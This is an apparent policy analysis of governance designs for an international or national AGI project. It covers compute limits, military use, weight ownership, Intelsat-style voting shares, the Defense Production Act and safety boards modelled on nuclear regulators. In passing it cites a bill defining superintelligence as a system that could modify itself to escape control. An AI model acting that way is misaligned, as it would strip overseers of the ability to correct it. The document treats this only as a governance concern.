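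Intelsat for AGI takes the middle course. Member countries would agree not to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP unless the project approved the run and could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". The limit is 100 times the AI Act's threshold and is meant to cover only the largest runs, but the leading companies may have passed it already. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four to five times a year. On that trend, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used 2 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Most companies do not publish these figures, so a treaty would also have to require companies to report them.

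Private developers' clusters are large enough to reach 10^27 FLOP. Petropoulos and colleagues noted in early 2025 that these developers were building clusters of more than 100,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, a rough figure for that generation, 100,000 of them would take about 116 days to reach that total. A cluster of 5,000, roughly what the EU's spending cap allowed for one of its public AI Factories, would need more than six years.

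A fixed limit also gets weaker as developers learn to do more with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, which is close to past estimates. A dangerous model that takes 10^28 FLOP to train in 2026, ten times the limit, would take about 3.7 × 10^26 in 2029. That is below the limit, so anyone could build it without permission. Developers can also add capability after the initial training, by training the model further on difficult tasks or by letting it compute for longer before it answers. If the treaty counted only a single "training run", a company could get around the limit by dividing the work into two runs.

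In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested starting the limit at 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's figure, and lowering it over time. But a falling limit covers more and more ordinary work. If a project started at MacAskill's 10^27 FLOP and cut the limit to a third each year, after two years it would be 1.1 × 10^26, less than the annual computing allotment the EFAI states are considering for their whole laboratory.

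Someone must also have the power to change the compute limit. MacAskill gives this power to Intelsat for AGI, and his list of decisions that need a two-thirds vote does not include it, so the United States could apparently change the limit with its own majority. A monopoly that sets the limit for everyone else has a reason to set it low. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, a 2025 US Senate bill that would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, takes the opposite approach. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. This prevents the regulator from expanding its authority on its own, but a divided Congress might leave an outdated limit in place for years. A treaty could combine the two approaches by requiring technical experts to review the limit every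 year and several countries to vote for any change.

### Military use

The strictest option is to exclude military work. The 1953 convention that founded CERN states that the organisation shall have "no concern with work for military requirements". Members of the original Intelsat took a different approach, and their armed forces set up separate satellite systems for military use. Neither approach transfers easily to a general-purpose model, because the same weights could help a hospital plan its rotas and a defence ministry plan an attack. A ban would therefore have to cover not only the research but also who may use the model and for what.

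At the other extreme, a clause could permit any lawful use. The American company Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over this wording in early 2026. Anthropic's military contract prohibited using its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that all Pentagon AI contracts adopt "any lawful use" terms within 180 days, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Congress had set no substantive rules for military AI, so "lawful" ruled out much less than it might appear to. In a secret project, the government's own lawyers would decide which uses were lawful.

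A founding text could take a middle course between these options by allowing defensive work such as finding flaws in software, listing specific forbidden uses, and requiring a vote of the members before any other military use. A phrase such as "for defensive purposes" would be too loose on its own, since most governments describe their armed forces as defensive. A coalition has a further reason to be specific, because if one member used the shared model in a war, the others would have helped to build a weapon used in it.

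### Ownership of results

The weights, the training methods, the discoveries made with the model and the revenue may each need a different owner. CERN's convention requires the organisation to publish its results or make them generally available. Applying that rule to AI weights would make the model available to everyone, including the rivals and criminals the project is meant to guard against.

The original Intelsat gave its members free access to all inventions and technical information, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). This was valuable to European countries that wanted to learn the technology. In an AI treaty, a member could read "technical information" as including the weights, and nine governments might then each hold a copy they could run without the others' consent. MacAskill would make the organisation the owner of the models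 and other intellectual property. Transferring those rights to a company or releasing the weights would require a two-thirds vote.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose tying the terms of access to how dangerous a model is. The European laboratory would publish its early models. Once a model became too risky to publish, the laboratory would license the weights to vetted companies in return for funding. For the most dangerous models, it would keep the weights and sell only answers from its own computers. The blueprint would need to specify the tests that move a model from one stage to the next, because the laboratory would have a financial reason to prefer licensing and member states would have a political reason to prefer publication. Because publication is irreversible, doubtful cases should start in the most restrictive stage.

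If the text does not specify ownership, the contractor is likely to benefit. Its engineers learn the methods while training the project's model and can use them almost immediately on the contractor's own models. A contract could forbid this, but that ban would be much harder to enforce than a ban on copying files.

### An end or renegotiation date

Intelsat's founders reached agreement quickly by making their first terms temporary. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that favoured the United States and committed everyone to negotiate definitive ones later. The organisation launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, when the new negotiations began. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited American voting power and gradually moved management from an American company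 to Intelsat itself, finishing in 1979.

MacAskill copies this design. His treaty would be interim, and members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when a system had met the definition of AGI. Whoever benefited from the interim terms would want experts who were cautious about declaring AGI, because each year they waited would add a year to the interim period, up to the 2045 limit.

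The precedent is also weaker than it looks. The United States wanted its allies' goodwill in the Cold War, and it needed other countries to build ground stations or let American firms build them. A country that controlled superintelligence might need nothing from its partners, and five years could be long enough for it to become too powerful to challenge. The partners would do better to renegotiate before AGI, once AI reaches a specified capability such as automating most AI research.

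The treaty must also specify what happens if the talks fail. If the interim terms continue, the leading state can keep its special privileges by refusing to agree. If the whole treaty lapses, so do the limits on training outside the project and the protection of the weights, and any member would be free to race. The treaty could instead end the leading state's special privileges at the deadline while keeping the safety and security rules in force.

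### The legal basis in the United States

A president who wanted to start quickly would probably look first at the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In 2023, President Joe Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests, in an order that Trump later withdrew. The powers that would matter for an AI project are stronger, and the table shows how far they might go.

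| Government action | Support in the Act |
|---|---|
| Put the project's orders for existing chips or AI services ahead of other customers' | Well established |
| Reserve the largest data centres for the project | Fits broad wording on allocation, which presidents have barely used since the Korean War |
| Make a company accept a contract for a new kind of model | Disputed, because the Act does not clearly cover products that a company does not normally supply |
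| Take ownership of a company or its weights | Not among the powers to set priorities, compel contracts and allocate supplies |

Hastings-Woodhouse explains how the second power could create a monopoly. If the government allocated nearly all the large clusters to its own project, no company could find enough computing power for a rival training run. The result would be similar to banning outside training or nationalising companies, but the government would not have to do either. She cautions that lawyers dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

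The dispute with Anthropic nearly became a test case. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the government might have made. It could have asked for the existing model without the contract's restrictions, where he thinks the Act's broad wording arguably favours the government. Or it could have ordered Anthropic to retrain the model without its safety limits, which would look much more like demanding a new product and might violate the company's freedom of speech. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said either use would be unprecedented. Within days the administration had apparently dropped the threat and labelled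 Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, Lawfare reported, so no court ruled on the question.

Trump says that existing laws, including the Defense Production Act, give him enough power to deal with threats from AI, as Phillips (2026) reported in September in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*. The Act was then due to expire in December, and an AI project that depended on it would be at risk each time Congress had to renew it. Using the Act aggressively could also make renewal harder. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that turning it against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Grabow (2026), writing from a free-market perspective in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises presidents of both parties for making it a general tool for intervening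 in the economy.

Courts are a further obstacle. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. More recently the Court has been sceptical of presidents who claim vast powers from ambiguous wording. A frontier project would also need far more money from Congress than Genesis receives.

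The strongest reason to establish the project by statute is that a president can rewrite an executive order at any time. Limits on military use, or a board with power to refuse a training run, would do little to restrain a president who could remove them with a signature. But passing a statute takes longer than issuing an order. In 1961, when officials were debating who should own the American part of the satellite system, the Defense Department preferred private ownership partly because it feared that legislation would be slow. The administration went to Congress anyway, and the law passed in 1962. AI developers might make a great deal of progress in a year, so supporters of a national project would need to draft the statute well before they wanted to use it.

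No such statute exists. The closest is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would make developers submit advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A company that refused could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would also draw up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, but the bill does not authorise a takeover. The first plan for federal oversight would be due within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

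The bill counts a system as "superintelligence" once it matches people in most domains, can work independently for long periods and could potentially modify itself to escape control. Many authors would call such a system AGI, so nationalisation could come up earlier than the word "superintelligence" suggests. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, calls the bill "an exciting step" with a few small problems. The AGORA archive of AI laws still listed the bill as a proposal in February 2026.

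### A European legal form and budget

European governments could use an existing legal form, the Joint Undertaking, which the EU can establish under Article 187 of its founding treaty to run research programmes with companies and member states. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend it for the laboratory they propose, after commissioning a comparison of six existing institutions. A Joint Undertaking can take public and private money, develop commercial products, admit non-EU countries and set its own salaries. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys Europe's supercomputers, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it.

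They reject an intergovernmental organisation like CERN because negotiating one takes years. They also reject the European Research Council model because the council funds scientists but cannot act as a legal entity or work with private partners as the laboratory would need to.

EuroHPC also shows that an organisation can be slow despite a flexible legal form. Its founders chose restrictive staff rules. In 2023 it recruited only 21 more people, bringing the total to 36, and blamed a shortage of administrators and rare specialists. A laboratory that competes with American AI companies for researchers would need the founding regulation to guarantee its freedom to set pay.

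Article 187 is a legal basis for research, so a Joint Undertaking could not forbid companies to train their own models. Military work would be awkward too, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The form suits a laboratory meant to add a trustworthy option to the market, but governments that wanted a monopoly would also need separate laws.

The blueprint puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, roughly 300 times the budget of the RAISE pilot. About €25 billion would go to data centres, leaving €5–10 billion for researchers, grants and everything else. The money would come mainly from the EU, national governments and private partners, with some income from licences and rented computing. AI chips last about four years, so the laboratory would face another large bill soon after the first funding period ended. The blueprint calls for long commitments like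 those at CERN, where members promise at least seven years of funding. The whole budget is still less than 5% of the $1 trillion that MacAskill expects a single training run to cost by the end of the decade.

The laboratory would divide its research into two tracks. On the outside track, programme directors would fund teams at universities and companies across Europe, in the style of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Each director would spend three months defending a plan before experts and then have wide freedom for five to seven years. The proposal allows for perhaps only one programme in ten reaching its goal. On the in-house track, permanent teams would work at a central site on large models and sensitive subjects such as cyberattacks.

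This arrangement spreads money among member countries without spreading the most dangerous work, but it depends on someone sorting the programmes correctly at the start. A university team might set out to find flaws in software and discover a general method for breaking into networks. By then, students and foreign visitors may have seen the work. The founding rules should let the laboratory move a programme in-house at short notice and compensate the university. Without compensation, the university's researchers will have a reason to play down what they have found.

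### Who builds the system

A state laboratory employs the researchers itself, so the government keeps the know-how and can give direct orders, and no shareholder profits from haste. The laboratory is most likely to fail by never assembling a team good enough to compete, as EuroHPC's hiring troubles suggest. The government also needs time to build an organisation that the companies already have.

The Manhattan Project avoided that delay by hiring industrial firms to work in government-owned plants. At Hanford, DuPont worked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar and left the patents to the government. The Army set the goals and security rules, and DuPont supplied engineers who had designed large factories. DuPont had no bomb business to protect, but an AI company would have a commercial model that competed for the same staff and could benefit from the same discoveries. It might assign its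 second-best people to the government's contract, or learn from the work at public expense. The government would also find it hard to replace the company's engineers once they were the only ones who understood the system.

Intelsat's member governments used a separate company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to manage the system and hire other firms through competitive contracts. Companies from member countries received work in proportion to their country's investment only if their price and quality were competitive. The US Congress had created COMSAT in 1962 as a private company under government influence. Telecommunications carriers owned half its shares, the public owned the other half, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors.

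This model suits a coalition because governments can leave technical management to specialists and still change suppliers. But COMSAT was subject to one country's laws, and it ordered the first satellite before the other governments signed the interim agreements. An American manager of an AGI project could similarly choose the developer and the design before its partners had a say. Competition among suppliers may not last. If three companies bid for the first model and the winner receives ten times more compute than the others can afford, there may be only one credible bidder for the second. MacAskill would let the project contract one or more companies. Paying two to build separate models would cost more, but the project could still dismiss one of them.

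The builder also depends on what members contribute. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is a warning against relying on contributions in kind. Its seven members, which include the EU, the United States, China and Russia, provide most of their share as finished components instead of money, so that each member's industry gains experience. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and operation to begin in 2016. The 2024 schedule has research starting in 2034, and cost estimates have risen above €20 billion. The total cost is uncertain because each member pays its own manufacturers. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated it at $65 billion, about three times the organisation's own figure.

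The division of work made ITER's problems worse. The central organisation was responsible for the schedule but did not control the factories. Europe and South Korea each made sections of the same steel vessel, and when the edges of some sections did not match the design, the central organisation had to repair them before welding the vessel together. ITER would have been difficult under any arrangement, since nobody had built such a machine before, and the pandemic added to the delays.

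An AI coalition could repeat this with data centres. If nine members each had a 90% chance of delivering a part on time, and their delays were independent, there would be a 39% chance of all nine parts arriving on time. MacAskill's treaty lets members contribute services or products instead of money, and the EFAI states are considering contributing processor-hours. Contributions in kind might work for separate experiments, but the chips in one large training run have to work together, and those that arrive two years late are already halfway to obsolete. Members could instead pay cash into a common fund and let the project buy what it needs. Some would object that their own firms might win no contracts, which is why ITER's members chose to contribute components. If members insist on contributing equipment, the project should at least set the technical standards, inspect the work during construction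 and have the right to buy a replacement at a late member's expense.

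## Dividing votes among member states

A coalition needs voting rules that both the leading state and its partners will accept. The leading state could try to build AGI alone, so it will join only if it keeps most of its control. Its partners will join only if they can prevent what they fear most, such as a model loyal to one country. Forethought's plan would give the partners a say over only a few decisions, so the value of that say depends on which decisions it covers and on the vote-counting rules, where a small change can remove it completely.

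### Equal votes, weighted votes and vetoes

CERN gives each member state one vote, and its council decides most questions by simple majority. Chatham House argues that this prevents any one state from abusing its position. A few decisions need more support. For example, CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* requires two thirds of all member states to agree before the organisation moves its seat from Geneva. Under the voting article in the UK Treaty Series (1960), a state generally has no vote on a supplementary programme that it doesn't help to fund, and it loses its vote entirely if it falls about two years behind on its contributions.

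Equal votes suit a physics laboratory, where a government that loses a vote may only have to help pay for an experiment it didn't want. The United States would probably refuse to join an AGI project on those terms. Among the nine founders of Intelsat for AGI, the five smallest have about 19% of the founders' combined population but would have a majority of the votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports that the United States has stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted voting. That overview is a rough survey based partly on conversations with language models, so it is weak evidence about American motives.

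The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives larger economies more votes and requires large majorities for important decisions. Some financial decisions need 70% of the votes, while amendments and changes to members' quotas need 85%. Any country with more than 15% of the votes can therefore block either, and only the United States has that many. Powerful states readily accept this arrangement, but it is difficult to change later. According to Forethought, the 85% rule has stalled proposals to give China and Europe a larger share.

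The UN Security Council gives each of its 15 members one vote and lets any of the five permanent members veto a decision. The permanent members insisted on the veto, while smaller countries insisted on a threshold of nine votes, so the permanent members need at least four others to pass anything. The veto protects all the major powers, but the council can do nothing when they disagree. In an AGI project, vetoes for all nine founders would likewise let any one of them stop the work.

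Posner and Sykes, in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014), find every major voting system unsatisfactory because it is hard to make decisions efficiently while protecting members' legitimate interests. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes and the total cost rises with the square of the number bought, so ten votes cost 100 times as much as one. A state could then buy more votes on the questions that matter most to it. They concede that the idea may be too unusual to adopt soon. In an AGI project, it would also favour the richest members.

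### Intelsat's rules of 1964

Intelsat combined weighted votes with a limited veto for the smaller members. The United States had the technology and money to build a satellite system without them. But President John F. Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race, and his officials feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries. The government committed to an international system before consulting any other country, according to Forethought's history of the organisation.

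European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc instead. The United States insisted that Canada, Japan and Australia join the talks as a counterweight, and the final voting rules reflected this. Members' votes were based on estimates of their telephone traffic. These estimates included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam.

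The founding agreement, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists the opening shares.

| Member or group | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% |
| Britain | 8.4% |
| France | 6.1% |
| West Germany | 6.1% |
| Other European members | 9.9% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan together | 8.5% |

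Countries that joined later could receive at most 17% of the votes in total, and the other members' shares would shrink proportionally, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6% (61% × 0.83). Forethought gives an opening share of 60.1% and a minimum of 50.5%, but a 17% reduction would take 60.1% down to 49.9%, so the agreement's figure of 61% is more likely to be right.

The United States could decide ordinary questions alone, but the committee could meet only if other members with at least 8.5% of the votes also attended. Fourteen kinds of decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%. These included decisions about the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, prices, the terms for new members, recommended amendments and COMSAT's fee for managing the system.

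Canada, Australia and Japan together could supply only 8.5% of the votes, so the United States also needed at least 4% from Europe. Britain, France or West Germany could each provide that alone. The Europeans could block a decision only if they stayed largely united. If only those three voted against it, the remaining members could still add 18.4% to the American votes, which was enough to pass it.

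The Europeans could not use this power to delay the first satellites indefinitely. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra votes required fell to 8.5% for choosing the type of satellite and for the budgets, contracts and launches needed to reach basic global coverage. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the United States could go ahead without European support if all three agreed. The other ten kinds of decision still needed 12.5%, however long the dispute lasted.

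Europe's protection could also weaken as membership grew, because the 12.5% requirement stayed fixed while the founders' shares shrank. If new members had taken their full 17%, they could have supplied the whole 12.5% themselves. A treaty meant to protect particular countries should therefore require votes from those countries rather than from "other members", which could include any country that joins later.

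The agreement required members to try to decide unanimously, and they made most decisions that way. The voting rules still mattered, because everyone knew how a vote would go if the talks failed. A European government that expected to lose a vote had a reason to settle, and the United States had a reason to make concessions when it needed European support. A record of unanimous decisions therefore doesn't show how much influence the smaller members had.

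### The 40% cap of 1973

Under the definitive agreement, no member of the board, called a governor, could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much its country used the satellites. The board divided any excess equally among the other governors. An important decision needed either two thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of how many votes those in favor held. The rules appear in the United Nations Treaty Series under the title *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

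The second route ended the absolute American veto. On a board of 20, 17 governors could overrule the United States, so it needed three others to vote with it to block a proposal that everyone else supported.

Separate assemblies of governments and telecommunications bodies gave each member one vote, although the board made the main operating decisions. Under the agreement, the board's chairman settled disputes about whether a question was important enough to need the higher threshold. The governors, with one vote each, could overrule him if two thirds of those voting agreed.

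### Who would belong to Intelsat for AGI

The nine founders are the Five Eyes countries and four states in the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its leading role in chipmaking, because its exclusion might make China more willing to join. China, the EU and Taiwan could all become non-founding members. He assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder.

Forethought's version of the proposal divides the equity, and with it the votes, into four parts. The United States receives 52%, and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% is for all countries that respect the limit on training runs and do not attack members. Half of that 10% is divided equally between countries and half by population. The remaining 23% is for sale in stages to non-founding members, including companies. Companies receive profits but no votes.

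The reserved 10% would give outsiders money but little power. If all of roughly 190 countries qualified, India and China would receive the largest shares, about 0.9% each. A country needs more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board of governors, so neither would get one through its reserved shares alone. The proposal does not specify how the eight founders would divide their 15%, so a small founder could also fall short.

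The founders would also have to pay for their shares. If the project raised the $1 trillion that MacAskill expects one training run to cost, the eight founders together would owe $150 billion. If they split this equally, New Zealand would pay almost $19 billion, or about 7% of its annual output.

Intelsat had a much smaller version of this problem. Members based their first contributions on an estimated cost of $200 million. If costs rose above that, a member could decline to pay its share and others could pay instead. The committee then adjusted everyone's quotas, so a member that stopped paying lost votes. With the costs MacAskill expects, a similar rule could leave a few rich states with most of the votes after two or three training runs. Counting founders as well as votes would give poorer founders some protection.

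### Which decisions count as major

The United States could settle most questions with its 52%. The draft treaty requires two thirds of the votes for these decisions:

- which company develops the AI
- limits on the model specification, for instance to prevent loyalty to one country or person
- when to deploy a model
- when to release its weights
- whether to transfer intellectual property to a company
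- whether to exclude a country that wants to join and accepts the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements
- the policy that sets safety requirements as models become more capable

This list covers the choice of builder and the model's loyalties and release, but it leaves out the project's budget, the appointment of its director and the start of a training run. Partners at Intelsat had a say over budgets and large contracts, which let them influence the satellite system before it was built. The United States could decide without its partners how much computing power the AGI project uses for automated AI research, and they might get a vote only when the resulting model was ready to deploy.

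The treaty also needs to define "deploy". If it means only public release, the United States alone could approve internal deployment, including use of the model to design its successor. Someone must also decide which questions count as major. Without a rule like Intelsat's, the United States could use its simple majority to classify a disputed question as ordinary. The treaty should therefore list internal deployment as a major question and let a few founders together require the higher threshold in any doubtful case.

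### Counting to two thirds

The threshold seems to give the other founders a strong position. The United States and the eight other founders together hold 67% of the equity, just above the required 66.7%. If no other country supported a proposal, almost any founder could block it by voting against it.

But countries outside the founding group may also vote. If all the equity carries votes, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points, which it could get from countries that bought some of the 23%. Even if the eight other founders all objected, they could lose by 85% to 15%. Because the draft sets no limit, one country could also buy the entire 23% and then have more votes than those eight founders combined.

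The result also depends on whether non-voting shares stay in the total. If companies buy the whole 23% and members count only voting shares, the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, enough to make major decisions alone. The reserved 10% may not carry votes either, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. The table gives the four combinations, assuming that members count only voting shares. MacAskill does not give these percentages; they are calculated from the proposal's figures.

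| Buyers of the 23% | Does the reserved 10% carry votes? | US share of votes | Can the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52.0% | No |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | Yes |

This problem can arise even if companies buy nothing. The 23% goes on sale in stages, so all of it may be unsold on the first day. If unsold shares don't count, the United States starts with at least 67.5% of the votes. If the reserved shares carry votes once sold, its share falls below two thirds only after other countries have bought more than one percentage point of the 23%.

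MacAskill's summary of the proposal includes a second requirement that would prevent this. Major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The United States would need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block a decision. The draft treaty text omits this requirement, so if governments signed it and companies bought the 23%, the United States might be able to change the model specification, release the weights or rewrite the treaty without any foreign votes.

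The simplest correction is to put the founders' requirement in the treaty and require the same majority of founders to amend it. Drafters could also copy Intelsat's first voting formula, which required the largest member's votes plus a fixed number from others. Under that formula, the United States could never pass a major decision alone, however many shares lost their votes. The extra votes should come from the other founders, to avoid the weakness in Europe's protection.

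Raising the threshold would work less well. If all the equity carried votes and major decisions required 85% of them, the eight founders together still could not block a proposal that everyone else supported. But a country that bought more than 15% of the equity could block major decisions alone.

A 40% cap on votes would limit the United States more than the founders' requirement. If every other share carried votes, the United States would need 26.7 percentage points from other countries for a two-thirds majority, instead of 14.7, and it could no longer decide ordinary questions alone. It accepted such a cap at Intelsat only after nine years. Asking for one at the start might persuade it to build AGI alone, whereas the founders' requirement would still let it decide ordinary questions by itself.

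### Deadlock

The more countries that can block a decision, the more likely the project is to get stuck. Forethought cites a survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 international organisations, who rated organisations that require consensus as less effective at solving problems. The survey recorded opinions rather than measured results, and organisations may choose consensus because they deal with contentious subjects, which could itself make their problems harder to solve.

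The effect of a deadlock depends on what happens by default. If members cannot agree to release a model's weights, the weights stay secret, which a cautious member can accept. But if they cannot agree on limits to the model specification, the United States could still approve training with its simple majority, and developers might build the model without those limits. The partners' power to block would then not protect them. The treaty should bar training until members have agreed on the limits and the safety policy.

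Intelsat's 60-day rule might help with some decisions. If members cannot agree which company to hire, lowering the threshold after two months would keep the project from losing the rest of the year. The same rule would be dangerous for decisions to release weights, because nobody can reverse a release and the United States could wait for the threshold to fall. Delay would also do more harm than it did in 1964 if a rival state were only a few months behind. Members could reduce delay by agreeing in advance on routine cases, such as minor updates to a deployed model, and voting only on new capabilities. A separate safety board could stop a risky step without a vote of the member governments.

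### Defection by the host state

Voting rules restrain the United States only if it obeys them, so MacAskill also proposes shutdown switches and splitting the model weights among the founding members.

Under the draft treaty, the other members could not enforce the rules against the United States without its support. Enforcement is a major decision, which requires two thirds of the votes, and they hold at most 48%. They would need a rule that suspends the vote of a country under investigation. There is precedent for this in rules on late payment. CERN members that pay late can lose their votes, and Intelsat suspended a late payer's rights after three months. If the United States could not vote and all other shares counted, its partners would need 32 of the remaining 48 percentage points.

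A country can also leave legally. Intelsat's members could withdraw on three months' notice, and the draft for the AGI project includes no rule on withdrawal. A long notice period would help only if the departing country also lost access to the weights and the jointly owned chips. Powerful members might even leave together, and the organisation would then lose its purpose. When some countries resisted new trade commitments, the major economies left the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and founded the World Trade Organization. The remaining members had to accept the new terms or lose the benefits of trading under the old ones.

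The United States could also weaken the project without leaving it. In 1965 the American government banned the launch of non-Intelsat communications satellites from its territory, but in 1984 President Ronald Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat. Under the draft AGI treaty, the United States could use its 52% of the vote to let an American company exceed the training limit, because such approvals are not listed as major decisions. The United States could then block enforcement if the company broke the conditions.

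### Limits of the satellite comparison

Forethought considers Intelsat evidence that a coalition can build a strategically important technology. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. But it is a single case, and its members mostly wanted the same thing, a working telephone network. Members of an AGI project might disagree about whether to build the next model at all.

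Satellites also had less military value, but American export rules still made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems. If similar rules kept foreign governors from seeing a model's test results, those governors would be voting on its deployment without knowing what it could do. A treaty would have to guarantee that every founder's representatives see the evidence before a major vote.

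The balance of power between members also differs. The United States did not need its partners' technology to build satellites, although it did need their agreement on radio frequencies. For AGI, it depends on foreign companies such as the Netherlands' ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. The partners can therefore ask for more than the Europeans could in 1964, but they may lose this advantage once the United States has enough chips or can make its own. Partners in an AGI project also could not count on the American lead shrinking. Intelsat's negotiators expected it to shrink, so the Europeans could accept a poor position at first and bargain for a better one later.

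## Setting up a board that can refuse a risky step

Government delegates can vote on who builds a model and who may use it, but few of them could judge whether it is safe to train. A project also needs a smaller board of experts who examine the evidence and, in stricter designs, can refuse permission to train. The board's value depends on whether its members can refuse the people running the project without losing their seats.

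### Builders, judges and strategists

Developers know a model better than anyone, but they have spent months on it and want to see it used. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that, without firm rules, the project would favour staff who are relaxed about the risks. Officials who fear that a rival will overtake them also have a reason to approve a risky step.

They may also be wrong about the rival. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed they had built the bomb with too little caution because of mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that a division outside the development teams track rivals, since developers could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.

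In her plan for a US project, technical teams train the models. Safety teams work on keeping them under control, with a separate team for each line of research because nobody knows which will succeed. Before each major step, the technical staff present the board with a safety case, a structured argument that the step is acceptably safe. A risk monitoring team makes its own estimate of the danger, and internal auditors check that everyone followed the rules.

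If a technical team finds a dangerous capability, it reports the finding to the board, the risk monitoring team, the auditors and designated officials in the executive branch, which makes it hard for one manager to suppress the report. The board decides whether the project may take the next step, while the president and the wider government decide questions of strategy, such as whether to open talks with a rival after a halt. The board should also appoint the head of the risk monitoring team, because a team whose jobs depended on the project's director would not be independent in practice.

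### Three precedents from nuclear history

The United States has had three kinds of board for nuclear matters, with very different powers.

| Body | What it oversees | What happens if it objects |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Committee (1945) | Policy on atomic weapons and nuclear energy | The president may ignore it |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) | The government's nuclear weapons sites | The Department of Energy must reply but may refuse |
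| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Civilian nuclear power | The operator must comply |

The Interim Committee's first duty was to advise on using the atomic bomb against Japan. Four physicists, who were not full members, advised the committee from a separate panel. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, officials set up the panel partly to appease scientists who were worried about being the first to use the bomb and about an arms race with the Soviet Union. The panel supported using the bomb, but many Manhattan Project scientists disagreed in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition. A binding vote for the panel would not have helped these scientists, because its four members did not share their view. A safety board therefore needs members with a range of views as well as power.

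The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the closest model for a board with binding authority. Its five commissioners set policy on reactor safety and make the final decision in disputes, while nearly 3,000 staff do most of the daily work. However, the Commission mainly regulates companies. Congress created a separate body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, to oversee the government's own weapons sites, and gave it only an advisory role. A binding board for a state AI project would have more power over secret government work than Congress gave that body, so defence officials would probably resist it.

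The president appoints the members of both nuclear bodies with the Senate's approval, and no more than three of each body's five members may belong to the same party. The law requires DNFSB members to be respected experts in nuclear safety, but the Commission's founding act sets no such standard. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose DNFSB members.

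The DNFSB's recent history shows how a department can weaken a board without changing the law. The Secretary of Energy must by law give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to sites, staff and information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. In July 2025, the DNFSB (2025) told Congress that the department had denied none of its requests in the previous six months. By April 2026, the DNFSB (2026) complained that the department had supplied only one of five items listed in a January report. In July 2026, the DNFSB (2026) reported outright refusals, some stemming from a memorandum the department's leaders had issued in March. The department had withheld senior officials' unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases, according to Neugeboren's (2026) *Here's why a top safety watchdog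 can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site*.

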